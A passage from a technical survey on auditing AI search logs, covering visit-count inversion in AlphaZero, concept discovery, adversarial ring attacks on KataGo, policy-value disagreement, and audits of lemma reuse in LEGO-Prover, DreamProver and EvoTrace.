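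The gaps also depend on the length of the search. With the same shares after 10,000 visits, λ would be about 0.01, and the gaps would shrink to 0.006 for B and 0.001 for C. A rejected move that keeps a fifth of the visits in a search that long is, by the search's estimates, very nearly as good as the chosen move.

These figures are approximate because the shares only approach the ideal distribution. If that distribution stays fixed during the search, Grill and colleagues show that each share is off by at most (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + Σ*N*), which is 0.02 in the example. Even if B's true share is 0.22 and C's is 0.08, B comes out below C by 0.011. But if A's is 0.68 and C's is 0.12, C comes out slightly better than A. The log is therefore enough to rank C above B, but not to tell whether C is worse than A.

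The ideal distribution also shifts during a real search, because *Q* changes as the tree grows. When the search finds a strong reply late, the counts take many more visits to reflect it, and until then the inversion gives an outdated value. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact distribution instead of the counts, and it outperformed the original, especially when searches were short.

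An auditor should count moves with no visits separately, as unexplored, even though the policy head gave them probabilities. AlphaZero-style programs typically start every *Q* at zero, so an unvisited move has a default value that isn't based on any evaluation. The log shows only that the move's selection score was never the highest.

When a log stores *Q*, an auditor can read the values directly and use the inversion as a check. If the stored and implied values differ by more than the approximation allows, either the values shifted late in the search or something has altered the log.

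Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer who doesn't know how an agent turns its goals into behaviour can fit almost any goal to that behaviour. The inversion avoids this problem because the selection formula is known and only the values are missing. But visit counts alone determine only the differences between values, because adding the same amount to every *q* and to α leaves the shares unchanged. Also, *q* is the search's estimate of a move, which may be wrong.

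### Finding reasons by comparing chosen and rejected lines

A recovered value shows how much the search preferred one move to another, but not why. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose in chess with lines it rejected in the same tree. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because some concept, such as active pieces, becomes more present along it, or because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. They discarded pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

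They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a position. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ those at step *t* of a rejected one. The concept vector *v* is the solution of

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t* up to *T*.

The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and minimizes ‖*v*‖₁, so a working version also needs a margin or some other condition to exclude it.

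Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, because the pair supplies only one constraint per step and the layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers per position. They therefore added rejected lines that branch off at later points, which leaves fewer vectors that fit and makes it less likely that a vector mixes unrelated concepts.

To test the method, they first applied a simpler form of it to concepts that people had already labelled. On positions not used for fitting, the constraints held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a standard set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Pushing the activations along a strategic concept's vector also made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme. This intervention matters for an audit because a network can represent a concept without using it to choose moves.

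They had no labels for new concepts, so they relied on filters. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. To test whether each concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on example positions for the concept, and measured its agreement with the final version on other examples. For comparison, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

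The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in human games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's positions consistently reconstructed its vector better than the human positions did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones. The filters select for usefulness and novelty, which suits the aim of teaching people, but an auditor would want to keep many of the discarded vectors, since a familiar or hard-to-teach concept can still explain a choice.

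Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the others between 2700 and 2800. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
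|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The study compared players only with their own earlier scores, on puzzles that varied in difficulty, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the gain. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

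An auditor can find the point of a move by comparing the chosen line with a rejected one. In one puzzle, AlphaZero, playing White, moved a bishop to g5, provoked a black pawn to advance to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster put the bishop on e3 at once, which looks quicker and more natural but doesn't draw the pawn forward. The pawn's position matters in a continuation where White gives up the queen. Its advance to h6 leaves the black king vulnerable enough to justify the sacrifice, which otherwise loses.

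The method needs the network's activations as well as the tree. If a log stores only moves and counts, an auditor with the same version of the network can recover the activations by running it on the stored positions. An auditor of a language model whose weights are private cannot do this. The concepts are also only intermediate aims toward winning the game, which was already known to be AlphaZero's final aim.

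### Language models as readers of search trees

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers plain-language questions about why a search chose an action. It saves the tree from each decision, uses a language model to work out which state and action the question concerns, and checks whether that part of the tree contains enough evidence. If it doesn't, the system runs more simulations from that point. The language model then writes an explanation from the counts, values and risk figures.

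The trial used FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On 21 questions written by the researchers, the model identified the right state 95% of the time and the right action 71% of the time. A separate rule-based step correctly judged whether the tree held enough evidence in all 21 cases. The final explanations contained all the required elements in 15 cases, but this test checked only whether the key facts appeared.

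A sample explanation in the paper shows that prose about a search tree can be inaccurate even when the tree faithfully records the search. The explanation is meant to say why the agent moved left. It correctly reports that this action had the highest average value, −0.733, against −0.761 for moving right and −0.789 for moving down. It then says that the agent rejected moving down because of its high risk, which it gives as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so by the lower figure the rejected action was safer. The explanation also leaves out the fourth action.

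The extra simulations also need a label. They are a form of replay and can show what the search would have found on a neglected branch. But the agent didn't have those results when it chose, so they can't have been its reason for the choice.

### KataGo's confidence in lost games

Search statistics can be recorded accurately even when the search's evaluations are badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained networks solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The most successful attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it, yet this attacker loses to human amateurs.

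More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games to this attacker. At 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97% of its games. It lost 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, in matches of 50 games each. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss, while the attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network differed clearly between them. Adversarial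 training changed the same channels.

The same value head supplied nearly all the evidence in the ten million visits, so if it misjudges rings in general, its errors don't average out. The visit counts also become less informative when every move looks won, because the values are then almost equal and the formula of Grill and colleagues gives visit shares close to the policy head's priors.

KataGo's value estimates predicted a win, which suggests that it lost its stones by mistake. This reading depends on knowing that the value head was trained to predict results. An auditor who saw only the moves, and assumed that KataGo plays well, might conclude that it lost them on purpose.

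KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training restored much of its success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine rounds of training between attacker and defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines these tests with the two May 2023 results from Wang and colleagues and the 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's summary of the later tests.

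| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Original attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, May 2023 | Original attack, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| The same, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
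| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence trained on attacks worked well against the attacks used in its training. New attackers still succeeded, often by varying the size of the ring or the stones inside it, though they generally needed more computation. The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause of the vulnerability. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer suggests that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn the many kinds of fight around them.

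In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The same shape is harmless in most games, so the network had probably learned to ignore the rule in such positions.

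KataGo has since become stronger in ordinary play. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's new transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the new ones resist ring attacks. Their own transformer did not resist them, and earlier versions of KataGo were vulnerable despite being strong against normal opponents.

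A match in July 2026 is weaker evidence on this point. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two, according to the Korean newspaper report *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) states that Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin played a long standard opening sequence to leave less space to fight over, a normal way to protect a lead.

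### When the policy and value heads disagree

So far "the network's preference" has referred to both the policy and the value, which may not match. AlphaZero's training penalizes policy errors and value errors separately and doesn't require the two outputs to be consistent. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and checked every legal position. It learned to play optimally, but in some positions the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss, sometimes with high confidence. The worst errors were in positions that training had rarely or never reached.

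The search hid these contradictions because it still ranked good moves highest. An auditor who looked only at moves or final visit counts would therefore miss them. To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a second policy. They apply the value head to the position after each legal move and give the move a probability proportional to *e* raised to the resulting value. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this second policy from the one based on visit counts.

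They also looked for errors in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They made AlphaZero play its least favoured move at every turn for 100,000 games, which took it into neglected positions, and collected the endgames where its value estimate was badly wrong. This produced 10,241 tic-tac-toe positions with an average divergence of 1.41, and 52,768 Connect Four positions with an average of 0.975. These positions were selected for large errors, so divergence in ordinary play may be much lower.

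The measure also has a floor that depends on the number of moves. Suppose a position has two legal moves, a certain win with value 1 and a certain loss with value −1. The value-based policy gives the winning move a probability of 88%, so a search that always picks it has a divergence of 0.13, although the two heads agree completely. With nine losing moves instead of one, the divergence is 0.80. An auditor should therefore compare networks on the same positions and not treat any single number as a threshold.

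Grupen and colleagues made that kind of comparison. They changed training so that AlphaZero sometimes chose its move from the value-based policy, and added rotated, reflected or colour-swapped positions where the value head was least consistent. On the collected positions, the divergence fell by 76% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 56.5% in Connect Four, but substantial value errors remained.

Agreement between the heads is weak reassurance, because both learn from the same games. The KataGo developer describes the gift attack as a blind spot of two or three moves that both heads share, so a test for disagreement could easily miss it.

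### From moves to programs

The inversion also works for program synthesis if the system selects candidates by a known formula and records both the guidance model's probabilities and the search's visit counts. The search may have returned to a program many times because of its high prior, as with move B, and a program it rarely tried may have scored nearly as well as the winner. The counts alone aren't enough to determine whether the search favored a program for its prior or its score. Comparing chosen and rejected candidates also works best when both start from the same point, as they do in a game tree.

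But a game gives the auditor two things that program synthesis usually lacks: a fixed goal and a complete list of legal moves. Because the rules fix the goal, the open question about AlphaZero is how it tries to win. In program synthesis the goal itself may be uncertain, as with the guides in the sorting search. The policy head also gives every legal move a probability, even if the search never tries it. A language model that writes whole functions has no such list to score, so there is no record of the programs it didn't write.

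The network also has little control over what a game log contains. It supplies priors and values, and the search procedure computes every count and average from them. The log has no field where the network could give a reason or describe a failed attempt. By contrast, when a language model writes the candidates, and sometimes notes about them, much of the log is its own text.

Program synthesis offers better evidence than Go in one respect. The value of a rejected Go move usually comes from the network being audited, which is why KataGo's logs contained so many confident but wrong estimates. A rejected program has normally failed a test run by separate software, and the guidance model's score doesn't affect the result.

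## LEGO-Prover: what a log of library updates showed about reuse

In the theorem prover LEGO-Prover, a language model writes the library entries, and a proof verifier confirms only that they are correct. The system has no formula like DreamCoder's for scoring additions. Outside researchers have examined its logs twice to find out whether the entries help with later problems.

The findings depend on distinguishing four events. A system stores an entry by adding it to the library and retrieves it by placing it in a prompt. The model uses the entry if the entry affects a solution, and reuses it if the entry affects a second one.

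### A prover and an evolver

*LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) describes two groups of processes that run side by side and share a library of lemmas, small theorems used as steps in larger proofs. One group, the prover, starts with a problem and an informal proof in English. It breaks the informal proof into steps and writes "requests", statements of lemmas that might help. It then retrieves four to six lemmas that resemble the requests or the problem, and writes a full proof for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. If a step fails, ordinary code tries replacing it with 11 standard tactics and an automated theorem prover. Lemmas that Isabelle accepts enter the library, and the statements of those it rejects become new requests.

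The evolver tries to prove the requests. It also rewrites stored lemmas in one of four ways, for example by replacing particular numbers with variables. A new lemma enters the library if Isabelle verifies it and it differs enough from the existing ones. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, of which 51% were rewritten versions of other lemmas, 38% were answers to requests, and 11% came from the prover's own proofs.

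On miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, LEGO-Prover solved 57% of the validation half and 50% of the test half, compared with 48% and 45.5% for the best earlier method. Wang, Xin and colleagues attributed the improvement to the growing library of reusable skills. As evidence, they reported that removing the library and the evolver reduced the share of validation problems solved, with 50 attempts per problem, from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of eight problems. Removing the evolver also removed much of the computation.

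### One lemma, reused once

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024), the first audit, used logs released by LEGO-Prover's designers. These logs cover only the final, successful attempts on solved problems, 495 across four experiments. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas the system learned, 1,233, or about 6%, appeared in the prover's prompts for those attempts. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

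The prover might have changed a comment or some spacing while copying, so the auditors also searched for the lemmas' names. Six names each appeared in two solutions, and no name appeared in more than two. This count is generous because it includes lemmas that match only in name. For example, the retrieved lemma *algebra_1_generalized* is the identity *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² = (*a* + *b*)² for natural numbers, but the solution's lemma of the same name expands (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *c*) for real numbers.

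LEGO-Prover's designers had themselves read 135 solved validation problems and judged that retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of them, or about 32 problems. In about half of these, the model had copied a lemma directly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found no lemma that appeared word for word in two solutions from the same experiment. Both findings can be true if each copied lemma appeared in only one solution.

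Of the copied lemmas, 71% came from the part of the evolver that answers requests, which supports this reading. A request arises from a particular problem, so the library may have served largely to pass lemmas between attempts at the same problem, with the prover asking for a lemma, the evolver proving it, and a later attempt using it. The auditors likewise suggested that the gains came from retrying failed steps.

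The released logs left out the evolver, which could have reused lemmas to write other lemmas. To test whether sharing helped, the auditors gave each problem its own library. Over two trials on 12 problems, the normal system solved one more problem than this version. The result is weak evidence, because a library built from only 12 problems contains little that could be shared.

### Testing for looser kinds of reuse

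For the follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover themselves with three OpenAI models. They could afford the full test set only for gpt-4o-mini, so they ran gpt-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini on random subsets. Each row of the table sums three runs. The "use" columns count solutions that contain a retrieved lemma or its name, and the "reuse" columns count lemmas that appear in at least two solutions.

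| Model | Share of test set | Solutions | Verbatim use | Name use | Verbatim reuse | Name reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100% | 189 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| gpt-4o | 20% | 43 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4o | 10% | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The single reused name came from a faulty step that the correction code replaced, so the name does not appear in the final proof. With gpt-4o-mini, only 13 solutions in three runs copied a lemma exactly. This left few chances for the same lemma to turn up twice, which makes the zeros for verbatim reuse less surprising.

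A looser test matters more, because LEGO-Prover had already conceded that direct copying solved few problems. It argued that many other lemmas were "very helpful as reference examples". In one case, the model retrieved a proof by induction about the product of 4*k* for *k* from 1 to *n* and used it as a pattern for proving a different product formula.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call this kind of borrowing soft use, and soft reuse if it happens in two or more solutions. They measure it with a modified edit distance. Split a lemma into *N* words and symbols at the spaces, and let *d* be the smallest number of these that one must delete or replace to make the lemma appear within the solution. Insertions cost nothing, because a solution normally contains more than one lemma. The score is then

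1 − *d*/*N*.

(The paper's text gives the formula as *d*/*N*, but near-copies score close to 1 in its examples, the reverse of what that formula would produce.) Each word of the lemma that isn't matched in order adds 1 to *d*, so the score is the largest share of the lemma that occurs in the solution in the same order.

One problem asks for the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴), which equals 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸. A retrieved lemma about the unrelated function 4ˣ + 6ˣ + 9ˣ scores 0.378 against the solution because Isabelle proofs share much routine wording. Two near-duplicate lemmas stating that *k*¹² = (*k*⁶)² score about 0.7, although the solution uses neither their statement nor their tactics. The lemma the model copied scores 0.96, with only its name and some parentheses changed. It covers the same product for any number of factors, but only for powers of 2 and 3, so it could help with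 few other problems.

Even irrelevant lemmas get a moderate score, so the auditors compared the retrieved lemmas with two other sets. The first contained lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written for the same problems but never shown to the prover, so any resemblance to a solution must come from shared style and subject matter. The second contained unrelated, human-written lemmas from the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs.

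For each pool, the auditors plotted the percentage of lemmas that reach a given score in at least one solution. This percentage fell to zero fastest for the human lemmas. At high scores, it stayed higher for retrieved lemmas than for lemmas never shown to the prover, which is evidence of soft use. To test for soft reuse, the auditors then counted only lemmas that reach the score in at least two solutions, and the difference between retrieved and unretrieved lemmas disappeared. When they counted problems instead of lemmas, soft reuse was close to zero by a score of 0.7, and it reached zero at a score where 30–40% of solved problems still showed soft use.

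This largely answers the defence that lemmas serve as reference examples, because the model did borrow from lemmas but usually borrowed from a given lemma for only one problem. However, the auditors acknowledge that their test could miss a solution that imitates only a lemma's general structure, and the designers' induction example is close to such a case. Retrieval also limited possible reuse, since some problems shared no retrieved lemma with any other problem.

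### The advantage at equal cost

Comparing costs can reveal benefits that the word-matching tests miss. Each LEGO-Prover attempt runs the evolver as well as a two-stage prover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared its cost with that of an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, an earlier system that turns the informal proof into an Isabelle proof without a library. They estimated that a LEGO-Prover attempt cost 5.84 times as much with gpt-4o-mini, 5.94 times as much with gpt-4o and 14.23 times as much with o3-mini.

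| Model and share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| gpt-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| gpt-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| gpt-4o, 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

LEGO-Prover leads in five of the six comparisons when the number of attempts is equal, but in only one when cost is equal, and by less than a percentage point. The smallest subsets contain only about 12 problems, so one problem shifts their results by about 8 percentage points.

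Cutting LEGO-Prover to as few as three attempts might not give its library enough time to grow, so the auditors also kept its full runs and gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts until the two had spent about the same. Draft-Sketch-Prove found far more proofs with gpt-4o-mini and about as many with gpt-4o. The auditors could not afford this check for o3-mini, so the conclusion is less secure for that model. If the evolver's hidden reuse of lemmas had been valuable, LEGO-Prover should have found more proofs for the same money.

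Another library system, TroVE, also lost most of its advantage when plain code generation was allowed the same number of model calls. TroVE writes Python functions to solve mathematics questions, and the 2024 audit found three successful reuses of its learned functions in 3,201 questions. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave each method 15 model calls per question. Plain generation solved 24%, double the figure that TroVE's designers had reported for it. TroVE solved 25% after the researchers fixed an error in its selection code that had lowered its score by 3 points.

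### Libraries that later problems do use

Xujie Si, who co-authored both audits of LEGO-Prover, later helped build a system with much better evidence of reuse. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's cycle, which is modelled on DreamCoder's. The system tries to prove a set of training theorems, groups the intermediate results by meaning, and uses a language model to propose more general lemmas that cover each group. It keeps the library below 100 entries by dropping the least used lemmas when it is full.

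| Area | Lemmas learned | Lemmas used on test theorems | Total uses | Proofs that use a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues count any use of a lemma on a test theorem as reuse, because the lemma came from training theorems. The audits of LEGO-Prover instead required a lemma to appear in two solutions. Subtracting each lemma's first use leaves 58 repeat uses in inequalities, but only 8 in number theory and 4 in combinatorics. The library transfers to new theorems in all three areas, but the evidence that a single lemma helps prove many theorems comes mainly from inequalities.

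DreamProver proved 104 of 154 inequality theorems with its library and 55 without it. A variant that retrieved lemmas in LEGO-Prover's manner proved 61. DreamProver also produced 48% fewer output tokens per test theorem than the strongest rival system, excluding the tokens used to build the library.

*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving software correct, generalizes code and theorems more explicitly. In one example, it takes a function that sorts numbers by their last digit, rewrites the insertion step to work with any sorting key, and updates the related theorems to match. With a library of 3,239 theorems and 1,609 pieces of code from other tasks, average success on three benchmarks rose from 63% to 73%, and completion time fell by 13%.

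### Retrieval without use

Even a drop in performance after removing a library doesn't prove that the model was using the content of its entries. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that store records of past tasks. One agent, ReasoningBank, keeps only short summaries. It did worse on web tasks without them, but did about as well with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols as with the real summaries. Other agents stored full records of past attempts, and most did much worse when the researchers swapped in records of unrelated tasks.

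A better control therefore keeps the prompt's format and changes which entries appear in it. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) built a library from 5,546 of a model's own proofs and tested the model on 744 other theorems. The model proved 49.5% with no examples, 49.6% with eight random proofs from the library, and 53.4% with eight relevant ones, so the gain must come from the content of the relevant proofs. Across three runs, relevant proofs led to 351 solutions that the model had missed without examples. Of these, 92% copied no retrieved proof verbatim, so a search for exact copies would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

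The reuse rate in a log can be much higher than the measured effect of reuse. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a library of specialized agents for parts of programming tasks. In one experiment, the system chose an existing agent over a new one in 79–86% of logged choices. In a separate test on 50 tasks with another model, the full system solved 30, a version with the reused content shuffled solved 28, and a version with no library solved 24. Each result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test can't show whether the content mattered.

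### Growth and the aim to generalize

The growth of LEGO-Prover's library of general-looking lemmas does not show that the guidance model aims to generalize, because a model could fill such a library just by following instructions. The prompts include instructions to write reusable lemmas that are as general as possible, and the evolver's prompts include instructions to replace numbers with variables. Lemmas must be correct and different from the others to be added, and the published design has no step for removing lemmas that the prover never uses.

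As with DreamCoder, a library's quality can depend more on the surrounding procedure than on the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues kept the model the same and removed parts of DreamProver's method. When they removed the repeated rounds of refinement, the number of inequality theorems proved fell from 104 to 76. When they also removed grouping, it fell to 53, slightly below the result with no library.

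The lack of reuse in LEGO-Prover is equally weak evidence that its models were not trying to write general lemmas. They may have tried and failed, or the problems may have had too little in common. A replay, which reruns a stored step with one change, would be more informative. An auditor could delete the request for general lemmas from a stored prompt, rerun it, and check whether the model still writes them.

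## EvoTrace: replaying 121 evolutionary runs

A replay needs the exact prompt, the model that answered it and the original checker. Pelleriti and colleagues designed the EvoTrace dataset for replays, and their EvoReplay software runs them. The dataset's runs come from evolutionary program search, the method behind FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly edits programs that scored well.

### From FunSearch to the open frameworks

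In FunSearch, people write most of each program in advance. For the cap set problem, fixed code builds the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority vector that the rules allow, and the language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that such functions are usually 10 to 20 lines long. Their system edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of language model samples, far fewer than FunSearch.

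Each round of AlphaEvolve starts with a parent, the program to improve, and several "inspirations", other programs from the archive. The prompt contains their code and scores. The model replies with edits, each pairing a passage in the parent with its replacement. Ordinary code applies the edits to produce a child, the checker runs the child, and the archive stores the result. Users can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, and a child that does poorly at one stage never reaches the next. The archive has separate islands, as in FunSearch, but top programs also migrate between them. Open frameworks soon followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes.

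The rule for choosing parents shapes the family tree. One of the rules in *ShinkaEvolve* ranks programs by score and picks the program of rank *r* as a parent with probability proportional to 1/*r*^α. With four programs and α = 1, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. At α = 0 all four are equally likely, and at a very large α the best program is almost always the parent. If most of a run's programs descend from one ancestor, the value of α may be the reason, and the guidance model doesn't control it.

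### What EvoTrace keeps and what never reaches it

EvoTrace covers 16 tasks. Six are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a square, and ten are C++ problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark built from programming contests. Five models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google wrote the edits, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

| Framework | Runs | Programs | Model calls | Calls per program |
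|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 44 | 4,267 | 5,064 | 1.2 |
| EvoX | 30 | 2,396 | 4,700 | 2.0 |
| GEPA | 29 | 2,137 | 4,194 | 2.0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 18 | 1,872 | 4,442 | 2.4 |

OpenEvolve is an open-source version of the basic design. In GEPA, a model first writes down lessons from failures. EvoX changes its search strategy during the run, and ShinkaEvolve switches between models according to their recent success.

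Pelleriti and colleagues excluded every trace they could not rerun with its original checker. This rule makes experiments possible, but it leaves out searches whose checker is private or no longer works.

ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter drops candidates before any dataset can collect them. It converts each new program into a list of numbers and compares it with the others on its island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.95 in the paper's example), a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system rejects near-copies without running them. The software's package page, *Automated Scientific Evolution*, lists a default threshold of 0.99 and up to three attempts. The system also asks for a new proposal when an edit is invalid. An auditor who reads the archive will therefore underestimate how often the model repeats itself or makes unusable edits. ShinkaEvolve makes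 2.4 calls per program, but some of them judge novelty or write summaries, so the auditor can't use that figure to count the dropped candidates.

The commercial version of AlphaEvolve keeps more, including the full source code and test results of every generated mutation, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. It also stores the model's name, except for experiments created before June 30, 2026 where no model was explicitly chosen. Those experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer listed as supported, so an auditor could read their traces but couldn't replay them through the service with the original model.

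### Frequent edits and helpful edits

To find out what kinds of changes the searches mostly made, Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model compare every child with its parent and assign one or more of nine labels. The labels are for changed numerical settings, small refinements, added components, replaced algorithms, speed-ups, bug fixes, deletions, reorganized code, and the addition or removal of an external library.

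Changes to settings were the most common edits. Edits involving external libraries were the most likely to raise the score, with an odds ratio of 3.58 across 104 edits. Speed-ups had a ratio of 1.61 (464 edits), and replaced algorithms had a ratio of 1.55 (1,075 edits). An odds ratio compares the odds of improvement for edits with a given label to the odds for edits without it. If 20% of other edits raised the score, a ratio of 3.58 would mean that 47% of library edits did.

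Tuning was still useful, as changes to settings were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits. The ratio for external libraries was nearly the same, at 1.34. About two-thirds of edits had more than one label, which makes it hard to tell which change improved the score. In the paper's clearest example of a library edit, the child program imports two optimization libraries and replaces the whole algorithm at the same time.

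To check the model's labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched completely for 74.5% of the edits. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.77 across the nine labels. Agreement was lowest for external libraries, so the largest odds ratio depends on the least reliable label. The first author had also drafted the original categories, and the 200 edits came from only three runs, so an independent person might agree with the model less often.

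### Deleted lines that return

In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored code that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. In one run, the model replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, brought back the old line a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again. The median gap between deletion and return was five rounds.

Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as identical to the deleted ones. According to an appendix, however, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact restorations must be lower.

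The rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs. The stock of deleted lines grows with every round, so a new line has more chances to match one even if the model's habits stay the same. The rise might also mean that the models were running out of ideas. An auditor could estimate the effect of the growing stock by comparing added lines with the deletions from a different run on the same task.

On one contest problem, 44% of Gemini 3 Flash's changed lines repeated a deleted line with different numbers, compared with 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The DeepSeek model's share fell to 2% when it had to write whole programs instead of edits. A log full of retuned constants may therefore reflect the reply format as much as the model.

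Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what its lineage has deleted. Testing this in a replay would also help explain why the model restores deleted lines. If it stopped restoring them, it had probably lacked information about earlier attempts; otherwise, it probably favours those lines for some other reason.

### Sending the same prompt again

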